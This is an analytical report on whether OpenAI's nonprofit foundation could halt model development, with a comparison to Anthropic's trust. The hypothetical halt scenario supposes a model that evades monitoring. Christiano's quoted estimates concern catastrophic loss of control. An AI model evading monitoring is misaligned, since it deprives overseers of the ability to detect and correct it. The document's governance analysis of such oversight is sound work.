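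The law professor Maroussia Lévesque makes a broader criticism. Her *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) compares OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that, whatever their structure, they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market". "All" may be too strong, because in September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). A company that always put money first would have been less likely to do this, although fear of lawsuits or embarrassment could also explain the decision. The decision does not show that the Foundation could force the company to hold back a model.

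### Nine people on both boards

The Foundation's board had eleven members after September 2026. Nine of them, all but Kolter and Paul Christiano, also served on the company's board, so they had to supervise themselves.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. This defense has some merit. Directors who serve on both boards know the business well, and the mission-only clause should keep their two roles from conflicting on safety issues.

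The conflict arises earlier, when the directors decide whether something is a safety issue. Directors who have helped the company's board plan a product launch may be slow to see that launch as dangerous. In 2025, Not for Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors could keep the two roles separate. It warned that if they became loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors would be "effectively meaningless" and would mainly protect those directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft.

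The two Foundation-only directors, Kolter and Christiano, can reverse the company board's rejection of a halt only if the vote was close. Suppose the company's nine directors reject a halt by five votes to four, and each votes the same way on the Foundation's board. If Kolter and Christiano both favor the halt, it passes there by six votes to five, and the Foundation can start replacing the directors who opposed it. If the company's board rejects the halt by six to three, it fails on the Foundation's board even with their support. Before Christiano joined, a five-to-four rejection would have led to a tie on the Foundation's board, and the halt would have failed. This assumes that the Foundation's board decides by simple majority and that no director steps aside because of a conflict of interest.

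The SSC can act without the full board on some matters, so the Foundation-only directors have more influence there. Kolter chairs the committee and Christiano is a member. The memorandum does not say how many members the committee must have or how it votes.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board on September 9, 2026. That day, he warned in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He put this risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable, and listed "slowing development as necessary" among the measures a developer could take.

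These views affect his legal position because they would make it hard for him to claim later that he had not considered the danger. They would also make it harder for the other directors to say that nobody had warned them. But his estimates cover the whole industry, so they do not show how much of the risk OpenAI could remove by halting alone. He also thinks that making the risk acceptable would take coordination within and between countries.

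Christiano did not promise to vote for any particular halt, so his statement does not support any claim by investors that he had made up his mind in advance. He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion".

*OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, called Christiano's appointment the "bare minimum" and suggested that it was a public relations move during an uproar over safety. The restructuring agreements required a second Foundation-only director within a year, and OpenAI met that deadline with about six weeks to spare. The timing does look convenient, but a director's motives for acting matter more than the company's motives for appointing him, and someone who wanted a quiet board would be very unlikely to have chosen Christiano.

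A stronger objection is that OpenAI appointed a newcomer, Christiano, so none of the existing directors had to leave the company's board. Paragraph 14 of the California memorandum refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning someone already on the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to serving only there. Delaware's summary requires only that two directors serve solely on the Foundation's board. A court would probably accept Christiano under both agreements, since the requirement's purpose is to put another independent person on the board. But adding Christiano did not reduce the overlap between the two boards, as moving one of the nine would have.

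### Directors with business interests in OpenAI's growth

Several directors have other reasons to want OpenAI to keep growing. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring agreements. Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, personally own shares in Cerebras. Altman also has a stake worth about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which has been discussing selling power to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run financial companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

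Those five directors are a minority of the Foundation's board but a majority of the company's. Not For Private Gain uses a broader test that includes holding interests in the AI sector, and counts a majority of each board as entangled with OpenAI's business.

The ties vary in strength, and their effect depends on the kind of halt. A bank whose staff use ChatGPT would lose little if the next model came out six months late. Cerebras could lose a great deal if OpenAI stopped training or wound down, because OpenAI would need fewer chips. Altman and D'Angelo, who own Cerebras shares, therefore have the clearest personal reason to oppose a long halt, although owning the shares does not prove that either acted improperly. Whether a court would apply the entire fairness test to a vote to continue would depend on the size of the stakes and how many of the voting directors held them.

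The memorandum does little about these ties. Paragraph 15 requires most of the company's directors to be independent. Employees and managers don't qualify, nor does anyone with an interest that could compromise their judgment, but the company's own board decides who has such an interest. The paragraph does not apply to the Foundation's board. OpenAI described every director except Altman as independent when it published its new structure in 2025. Paragraph 16 requires a conflict-of-interest policy, but OpenAI has not released the details.

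The Foundation also gains from growth. Its warrant pays out only if the share price reaches a level that would value the company at over $5 trillion, assuming the number of shares stays the same. Not for Private Gain raises the concern that this could lead the SSC to favor speed over caution. The law does not treat money for the charity as a personal conflict of interest for the directors, but it may still influence them, particularly because a large grant is easier to picture than a catastrophe that never happens.

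### Staff, lawyers and training

The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. In one incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. A few directors could not review that much material themselves, so they would depend on summaries.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had no chief executive and had made its first full-time hires in March, mainly to run its grant programs. When Musk's lawyers asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor testified that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

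Taylor's answer is reasonable about research, because a supervisor does not need its own laboratory. But the SSC needs people who can judge the quality of the company's tests. At present it seems to depend on the company's safety staff, whose position is not secure. *OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years. The California agreement requires the company to provide what the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board has the final word on how much that is. *OpenAI Report Card* is therefore wrong to say that the agreement requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly, but if the committee is short of staff, the Foundation's directors are at least as responsible as the company.

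It is also unknown whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. OpenAI says independent financial advisers helped the board assess the restructuring, but a deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company signed the California memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. Sharing lawyers is common within a corporate group and usually harmless, but it would be a serious problem in a dispute over a halt, because the directors would be asking the company's lawyers whether the board could overrule the company. A cautious lawyer would probably tell the directors to hire other lawyers, which could take days.

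Under paragraph 21, the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the yearly training for directors who serve on both boards, so an employee of the company helps teach the directors when they should put the mission ahead of the company's profits. This is a smaller problem than the lack of staff, because the outside lawyers must be experts in corporate and nonprofit governance, but a trainer chosen by the Foundation would be better.

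The Foundation could fix most of these problems without anyone's permission. Its board could hire lawyers and a small technical staff, demand any further help it needs from the company, and move more of its members off the company's board. It can easily afford this, since it announced plans in March to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Until it makes these changes, the SSC can probably delay a release when the company's own staff are worried, but it would struggle to challenge management when those staff report no problems.

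### The missing annual report

Paragraph 17 requires the company to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain urged OpenAI to use the first report to explain what counts as a safety and security decision, when the SSC has required a delay, and what staff the committee has. It also asked how the SSC learned of recent security incidents and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

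OpenAI does not appear to have published the report by early December 2026, more than thirteen months after the restructuring closed. The memorandum gives no exact deadline, so OpenAI could argue that a report on its first year may come some weeks after that year ends, as company accounts do. That argument would excuse only a short delay, because the reports must appear "at least annually".

The company is also an odd choice to report on how well the Foundation supervises it. The Foundation could publish its own account of the SSC's work, and it could release the 2024 resolution without waiting for the company, since the Foundation's board adopted it.

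## How investors, partners and staff can block or reverse a halt

Even a board with all the legal powers it needs can fail to make a halt last. Investors supply much of OpenAI's cash, Microsoft and other companies supply its computing power, and its researchers can quit at any time. Without going to court, each group can withdraw its support and damage the company so badly that the directors reverse the halt.

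### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The Foundation's board has fully tested its power over the business only once, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Four of its six members at the time made the decision: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The other two members were Altman and Brockman.

On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned as president that evening. Microsoft, which had put $10 billion into OpenAI earlier that year, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

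On Saturday, investors and OpenAI's own executives pressed the directors to bring Altman back. Many employees had been expecting to sell some of their shares, but according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, outside investors began pulling out of such sales and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero.

Talks over Altman's return failed on Sunday, and the board hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research group.

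On Monday, November 20, 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. The threat was credible because Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. The signatories also accused the board of telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

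Late on Tuesday, less than five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Bret Taylor became its chair, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined, and D'Angelo stayed. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

Sutskever's sworn testimony, given in October 2025 for the Musk lawsuit that went to trial in 2026, suggests that the decision to remove Altman was less impulsive than it looked. Sutskever had considered it for at least a year and had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of repeatedly lying and setting executives against one another. But he also called the process rushed, blamed the board's inexperience, and admitted that he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

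He confirmed that Toner had made the remark about destroying the company. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true, but did not think OpenAI was facing them. The remark is sound as a statement of charity law, because the directors owed their duty to the mission, not the business.

According to Sutskever, the directors also discussed a merger that weekend that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, but practical obstacles ended the talks. This is probably the closest OpenAI has come to doing what its stop-and-assist commitment describes, though the directors were trying to resolve a leadership crisis and had not concluded that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

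### What the dismissal showed about legal power

The board's legal authority held up. Some investors reportedly considered suing, but Altman returned before any did, and the terms they had accepted would have made a claim difficult. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for the new board. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its broad discretion in removing Altman, but his conduct had not required it to do so.

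The directors agreed to Altman's return because a laboratory without researchers could do little for the mission, which is a lawful reason for directors to change their minds. A director who still thought his return would harm the mission more than losing the staff, and agreed only to end an unpleasant week, would have had a much weaker legal defense.

The dismissal was not a decision to halt work. OpenAI kept selling its products and developing its models throughout, and WilmerHale found that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, which agrees with Toner's account. It is therefore uncertain how staff and investors would react to a halt. They might be more patient with a board that published alarming test results than they were with one that explained almost nothing. But a halt would affect their daily work and their wealth more directly and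 for longer than a change of chief executive.

### Investors who have not yet paid

OpenAI spends much more than it earns. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) reports a quarterly operating loss of about $13.5 billion, or $4.5 billion a month. OpenAI raised $122 billion earlier in 2026 and in September sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later lowered those targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, and had not completed the round by early December.

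Investors who have already paid cannot take their money back just because they dislike a halt. Their possible claims against the Foundation and the company's directors are weak, at least where the halt responds to a serious safety warning. Investors who have not yet signed anything have no legal claim, but they have more influence because they can refuse to invest.

Investors pull back easily, as they did from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) describes them reducing their commitments during a fall in AI stocks, when nobody at OpenAI had proposed a long halt. By early November the company had secured about $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

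A lower valuation would not be a disaster by itself. At $1.25 trillion, raising $20 billion costs the existing owners 1.6% of the company. If a halt cut the valuation in half, the same money would cost them 3.2%. The serious danger is that nobody invests at any price, because $20 billion covers about four and a half months of operating losses at the current rate. (Operating losses can include expenses that use no cash, such as pay in shares, so the money might last somewhat longer.)

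The largest backers can also offer computing capacity. Dina expects investors from the United Arab Emirates to lead the funding round, and the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new capacity in the region. If a halt drove these investors away, OpenAI could lose both their money and a future source of computing power.

### Microsoft's contract rights

Microsoft is OpenAI's main cloud provider, one of its largest shareholders and a licensee of its technology. Under the latest published terms, an amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced in April 2026, Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products must appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. OpenAI may now also sell its products through any other cloud. It pays Microsoft a share of its revenue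 through 2030, up to an undisclosed total. Quartz (2026) gives the rate as 20%.

None of these published terms obliges OpenAI to train or release a new model. If the SSC held back a model, OpenAI would not be offering it on any cloud, so it would not break its promise to offer products on Azure first. As far as the announcement shows, the revenue share does not guarantee a minimum payment. If a halt reduced OpenAI's sales by $1 billion, Microsoft would receive up to $200 million less but would apparently have no grounds to complain under the contract. The full contract might contain other obligations.

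The license is more of a problem for a board that wants to stop development altogether. Even if OpenAI stopped using its own models, Microsoft could keep using the licensed ones until 2032. The October 2025 version of the partnership also left Microsoft free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. OpenAI researchers who moved to Microsoft after a halt might therefore continue much of their work there, beyond the Foundation's control. During the 2023 crisis, Nadella said that Microsoft had the people, the computing power and the rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. It is unclear whether the license covers a model that OpenAI has only partly trained, or one that the SSC has refused to release.

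The Foundation's board has also lost a bargaining tool. OpenAI originally promised that licenses to AGI would benefit the nonprofit and humanity and would not go to investors. The board was to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, so it could have threatened to cut Microsoft off from the most valuable technology. Microsoft's license now runs to a fixed date, and the revenue share continues "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

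### Who depends on whom for computing power

Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. OpenAI now has other suppliers, so Microsoft could do less damage, although moving a large service to another cloud takes time.

Microsoft would have good reason to complain about a halt, but it would be very reluctant to switch off the servers that run ChatGPT because that would also hurt its own business. Its agreements with OpenAI brought in about $10 billion in one quarter, nearly 11% of its revenue, according to the French news site 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Corden's *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026), published in August, reports on an analysis of how much Microsoft's AI revenue depends on OpenAI.

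The effect on Microsoft also depends on the kind of halt. A delayed release would cost it some sales. A training halt would leave existing products running on Azure and might free scarce chips for other customers. A wind-down would remove one of Microsoft's largest sources of revenue and probably much of the value of its stake, so it would fight a wind-down hardest.

### Staff who own shares

Employees cannot veto a halt, and their shares give them no right to have the research continue. But California makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable, so a researcher who dislikes a halt can usually start work at a rival within weeks.

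Employees' shares give them a strong interest in the company's growth. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes a February 2024 deal that let OpenAI employees sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a company valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The article puts the gain at nearly 300%, but the two valuations imply 176%. A researcher whose shares are worth $10 million at today's target valuation would lose $1 million if a halt reduced the price by a tenth, and might also have to wait much longer to sell.

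Employees who leave usually lose their unvested shares, which they receive only if they stay for a set time. In 2023 Microsoft greatly reduced the risk of leaving by offering jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Staff threats to quit over a halt are therefore likely to be most serious when another company has the money and computing power to hire whole teams.

Staff can also press for a halt. The SSC depends on the company's safety researchers to find dangerous behavior, and some employees might resign if the directors ignored it. The 700 people who signed the 2023 letter would not necessarily oppose every safety decision.

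### Bills that continue during a halt

OpenAI's commitments to buy computing power include a further $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure services, which would take more than six years to buy even at $10 billion a quarter. At the end of Microsoft's 2026 financial year, OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion in uncollected bills, according to the newsletter writer techstock01 in *Microsoft*.

Creditors can sue for money the company owes them, and the directors' duty to the mission does not cancel a valid contract. But creditors could not ordinarily force the company to train a model. A court would order it to pay for the chips it had contracted for, and the company could leave them idle, use them for safety research or try to sell the computing time to someone else.

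The commitment totals reported in the news probably overstate what OpenAI must pay. Kitson notes that some of its spending commitments are not binding. A company can drop those during a halt without owing damages. Other commitments may let the buyer delay or cancel for a fee. A director would need to see the contracts before accepting a claim that the company cannot afford to pause.

If the company ran out of money, its creditors would gain much more power over it. Delaware law lets creditors of an insolvent corporation sue its directors on the corporation's behalf. In bankruptcy, a judge could approve the sale of the company's technology to the highest bidder, and it is uncertain whether the Foundation's approval rights would prevent that. A badly financed halt could leave a less careful developer owning the models the board had thought too dangerous.

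| Who applies the pressure | Legal rights | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Existing investors | Can bring claims against directors or the Foundation, usually weak on safety issues | Can refuse to invest again |
| New investors | None until they sign | Can withhold up to $20 billion, or demand a lower price |
| Microsoft | Can collect its bills and revenue share, and use licensed technology through 2032 | Can hire staff and offer or refuse favorable terms on computing power |
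| Employees | Can resign and join a competitor | Can threaten to leave together |
| Suppliers and lenders | Can collect what the company owes, and in insolvency may sue or seek a sale of assets | Can refuse new credit or future capacity |

No published term lets investors, partners or staff order the company to resume training. Their strongest influence comes from actions they are free to take and that a court could not easily forbid.

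Threats of this kind can also give the directors a lawful reason to yield. On safety issues, the company's directors may not consider investors' losses. But if 500 researchers say they will move to a less careful developer unless the halt ends, the directors may honestly conclude that continuing it would increase the danger to humanity, and resume training for the sake of the mission. The certificate allows that reason even though the threat arises from a private financial interest. Before relying on such a threat, the directors should at least ask how many people would really leave and whether the rival could use them.

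### The first month of a training halt

Suppose the company's board votes on the first of the month to stop training new models until its safety staff can explain why the latest one evades monitoring. Existing products stay on sale. The figures in this example are invented, except for the $4.5 billion monthly loss and the $20 billion that OpenAI hopes to raise.

On the first day, engineers save the unfinished model so that they can resume training later, and the chips become available for other work. The board's lawyers consider the open funding round. OpenAI could hardly keep the halt secret while raising money, because it could face fraud claims if it sold shares based on its plans for the next model and hid that it had stopped training it.

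During the first week of a halt, investors who have not signed ask for a lower price or leave. Those who have signed but not paid check whether their contracts let them withdraw after a major change in the business. Competitors call the company's researchers. The company postpones a planned sale of employees' shares because nobody can agree on a price, which angers some staff who had been counting on the money.

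In the second week of a halt, large customers ask when the next model will arrive, and suppliers ask whether the company still wants the capacity it has reserved. Microsoft keeps its license and revenue share, so it has no need to go to court, but it could offer jobs to the teams with the least work.

By the end of the month, the halt has probably reduced the company's losses. If training normally costs $3 billion a month and the company can avoid or resell a fifth of that, it saves $600 million. If it also loses 5% of its $3 billion in monthly sales, it forgoes $150 million. Its monthly loss then falls from $4.5 billion to about $4.05 billion.

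The funding round matters far more. If investors withdraw the whole $20 billion, the company loses more than forty times what the halt saved that month. A company with $40 billion in the bank could continue for almost ten months without new money, but one with $8 billion would last less than two. The same halt could therefore be manageable in the month after a large funding round but close to fatal to the company in the month before one.

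At this point the directors may face a shrinking research team, a failed funding round and a chief executive who wants to resume, even though no contract has forced the company to restart. If the original vote was five to four, one director who changes sides can end the halt. The Foundation could replace that director, but probably not quickly enough to relieve the pressure.

Stopping a single release for a few weeks would cause much less trouble, because training would continue and investors could still expect the product. A wind-down would be far worse, because employees would have no reason to wait, new investors would have nothing to buy, and suppliers would want payment before the money ran out. Directors would need a plan for the staff and the models before announcing a wind-down.

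### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI has started preparing to sell shares to the public but has postponed the sale. It filed confidentially with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave its valuation then as $852 billion. OpenAI must make the filing public at least 15 days before it starts formally marketing the shares.

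In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quotes him saying there was still much to do, including "what is going to be required for safety and alignment". By December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) put the expected date in the first half of 2027. Kitson links the postponement to Anthropic's stock market debut shortly before and to investors' doubts about OpenAI's price. Both explanations may be true, but only Altman's would suggest that OpenAI accepts financial costs for safety.

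If OpenAI listed its shares, the financial cost of a halt would be visible within minutes. Its valuation now changes mainly when it negotiates with investors, but a public company's share price changes throughout the trading day. Directors who announced a halt in the morning could see by lunchtime that the market valued the company at $100 billion less. The drop would not change their legal duties, but everyone at the company would see it, while the harm the directors hoped to prevent would remain an estimate.

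A halt would also be harder to keep quiet. The main American exchanges generally require companies to disclose important news promptly, and federal rules give a company four business days to report that a director has been removed. The Foundation could no longer replace directors and hope to settle the matter privately. Publicity might sometimes help the Foundation, since the board would have to give its reasons early, which the directors in 2023 failed to do.

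Shareholders in a listed company often sue when bad news lowers the share price. To win damages, they generally have to show that the company misled them, so a clear warning about the Foundation's powers would be a good defense. Bracy and Aguilar belong to a coalition that has asked the SEC to make OpenAI describe the risks of charitable control, and to delay the listing until it does. They point out that OpenAI would be the first company controlled by this kind of charity to go public. The SEC has proposed requiring less disclosure for higher-valued listings, which would leave such a warning more up to OpenAI.

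OpenAI would also have other legal risks to disclose. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) describes an investigation into subjects such as user data and the treatment of minors. Evidence that the company had ignored safety problems might worry public investors as much as a halt would, and directors could fairly point this out to colleagues who thought only a halt would be expensive.

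A public listing could either weaken or strengthen employee pressure against a halt. Once any initial ban on selling ended, employees could sell shares on any trading day without relying on the company to arrange a sale. Those who had already sold enough to retire comfortably might care less about the share price, but they could also resign more easily. A listing would also give the company a wider choice of investors and make it less dependent on a few large backers, though it would be unlikely to sell many new shares on good terms in the first weeks of a halt.

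### The "amoral drift" argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the events of 2023 to argue that OpenAI protected its mission against the wrong people. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had coined the term "amoral drift" for the way companies with many small shareholders lose their social commitments. For example, if a factory pays to keep a river clean, a bidder who plans to save money by polluting can offer its shareholders a high price. Each shareholder might prefer a clean river, but they sell without feeling responsible because no single small holding decides the outcome. The directors expect this, so they start polluting first to raise the share price and keep their jobs.

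OpenAI is well protected against that process because even a bidder who bought every ordinary share could not appoint a director. The protection would continue after a listing if the Class N stock remained in place.

The article's argument concerns "superstakeholders", people or companies that own a large share of future profits and also supply something the company cannot do without. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a halt can sell or sue. A researcher with shares can withhold the skill needed to build the next model, and Microsoft could withhold computing power. OpenAI limited investors' rights but then paid its researchers in equity, because a young company rarely has enough cash to pay them otherwise. On this view, paying in equity gave a strong profit motive to people who could cripple the company.

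According to the article, staff who earn only a salary normally prefer a stable employer to a risky one that might become enormously profitable, because they could lose their jobs and would get little of the gain. AI researchers with shares, by contrast, get much of the gain and can quickly find another job if the company fails. The article also suggests that the old board, which was remote from daily business, did not realize how staff and Microsoft would react. Sutskever's later testimony supports this.

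The argument is convincing about who had power in 2023 but less certain about why they used it, and the article concedes that it can only speculate about what happened. Employees were about to lose a great deal of money, but they had also just lost a leader whom many of them admired, and the board would not explain why. Some may have signed the letter because their colleagues had. These were all reasons to sign, so we cannot tell from the letter how much the shares mattered. A better test would be a halt for well-documented safety reasons under a chief executive who supported it. OpenAI's brief pause in August 2026 was a little like that and led to no known revolt, but management had chosen it and it affected only some training.

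The argument also implies that, because the two boards overlap, the present directors are less likely than the 2023 directors to be surprised by staff and investors, but more likely to decide against a halt before anyone threatens them.

Defenders of OpenAI's structure can reply that OpenAI told everyone about the mission in advance, first through the warnings in the capped-profit company's agreements and now through the mission-only clause. Anyone who buys shares on those terms presumably pays less because of the risk and cannot fairly complain if it comes true.

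This reply is a strong defense against a lawsuit, but it does little to reduce the bargaining power of investors and staff, because people who knew about a risk can still leave when it comes true. OpenAI's staff and investors had all received the warnings by November 2023, yet they did not accept the board's decision. Those events may have made the warnings less effective, since investors have now seen a board give way within a week and may assume that the next one would too. They would then invest at a price that barely allows for a halt, and would resist one harder.

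One of the two remedies the article considers is to tie part of employees' pay to safety, so that they receive more shares if the company meets its safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. A company could apply this to a halt by promising in advance that nobody would lose shares because the board had paused their project. Someone has to measure safety, however, and a board that has drifted from the mission could adjust the goals, so the article suggests an outside referee. Three-year share awards also do little about dangers that might appear ten years later.

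The other remedy is to raise money through unusual kinds of debt and pay important staff and suppliers in cash. One type of bond does not have to be repaid if the company meets its social goals. Another option is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. This would reduce the value of other shareholders' holdings, which gives them a reason to defend the mission. Both depend on finding lenders who care enough about safety to accept poor returns. OpenAI had trouble raising $20 billion on ordinary terms in the autumn of 2026, so such lenders probably could not supply more than a small part of what it spends.

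## Anthropic's trust and other arrangements that place a mission above investors

The pressures that could end a halt at OpenAI exist at any AI company that depends on investors, suppliers of computing power and researchers who own shares. Anthropic and some older companies have tried other ways of protecting a mission from investors. A halt depends on whether the people guarding the mission could order one and keep it in force despite objections.

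### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a for-profit company from the start and, like OpenAI's company, is a public benefit corporation. It listed its shares in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, guards the company's mission. It has seats for five trustees, who own no Anthropic stock, and it holds a single Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share carries no claim to profits but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The OpenAI Foundation has more power over OpenAI, because its Class N stock lets it appoint the whole board.

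In late October 2026 the trust had four members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That seems fair, since none of the four made their name in AI safety. In a dispute over a dangerous training run, they would have to rely on other people's technical judgment.

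Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic. They hold no shares in the company, but they could have other reasons to stay on good terms with it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee, but a rule against trustees leaving to work for Anthropic would remove the doubt.

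The trust has also been slow to use its power over the board. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that its appointees became a majority only on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined. One of the trust's other appointees resigned in May. The seat was still empty in early October, according to a forum post by loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell) and three others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally breaks ties, so he would have decided the matter if the trust's directors had voted then to stop a training run and the other three had opposed them.

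The trustees cannot order a halt themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy, so they must work through the directors they choose. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a stronger power to block major decisions, though Anthropic had not disclosed the terms of that power. The two accounts may be compatible. As loops explains, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gives the trust time to act through its directors.

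On a safety issue, even a board made up entirely of the trust's appointees would have more freedom to continue development than OpenAI's board has. Anthropic's filing describes the ordinary three-way balance, in which directors may weigh stockholders' losses. According to the filing, the trust's task is to help ensure that the company strikes this balance responsibly, which is weaker than a charity's duty to put its purpose first. The stated public benefit is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". The word "responsible" would support a pause, but a permanent end to development is hard to reconcile with a purpose of developing AI.

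### Why the trust is not supervised like a charity

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, meaning it has a stated aim but no named beneficiaries. Anthropic was never a nonprofit, so it had no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect when it raised money. It also has no agreements like those from OpenAI's restructuring. The trust's only important asset is a share with no economic value. The trust's aim also includes stockholders' returns, so a court would probably not treat it as a charity.

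The trust is much harder to observe from outside than the Foundation, which files yearly tax returns that anyone can read. The trust does not have to make public filings about its agreement. Under that agreement, the company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. Neither is likely to sue over the trustees' failure to order a halt.

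### Who can overrule the trustees

A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change or end the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this provision a "failsafe", and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". They noted in May 2026 that its full details were not public.

An automated summary on Longterm Wiki describes an earlier version of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, under which one route to changing the trust required 85% of the voting power. But loops found no override in the September 2026 version, which allows the Class T share to be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust agrees. The override must therefore have been in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published as of early October. Anthropic had also not published a related voting agreement, which loops said might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.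 Both documents might have become public as part of the listing.

The listing changed who holds the votes. Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders, and that share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The share lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If an 85% threshold still applied to all votes, outside stockholders could not reach it without the founders, who would need about 70% of everyone else's votes.

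Mowshowitz reads the filing as giving the power to overrule the trust to the founders and employees together. Employees get their own class of stock, Class E, which votes only on limited matters. If this reading is right, Fried and Reiter's description of investors as holding that power is out of date, and ordinary investors could no longer end a halt by dismissing the trustees. But Anthropic's staff, who own shares and might lose their projects in a halt, would have a formal vote as well as the threat to quit that OpenAI's staff used in November 2023.

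A halt that the founders supported could probably last a long time. Public stockholders could not vote it down, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the listing, although the company had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. If the founders opposed a halt, the outcome would depend on whether the employees sided with them or with the trust. The founders' incentives are mixed, because each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $20 billion at the offering price, but has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Dissolving the company would be even harder for the trust, because Delaware law generally requires a stockholder vote as well as a board vote.

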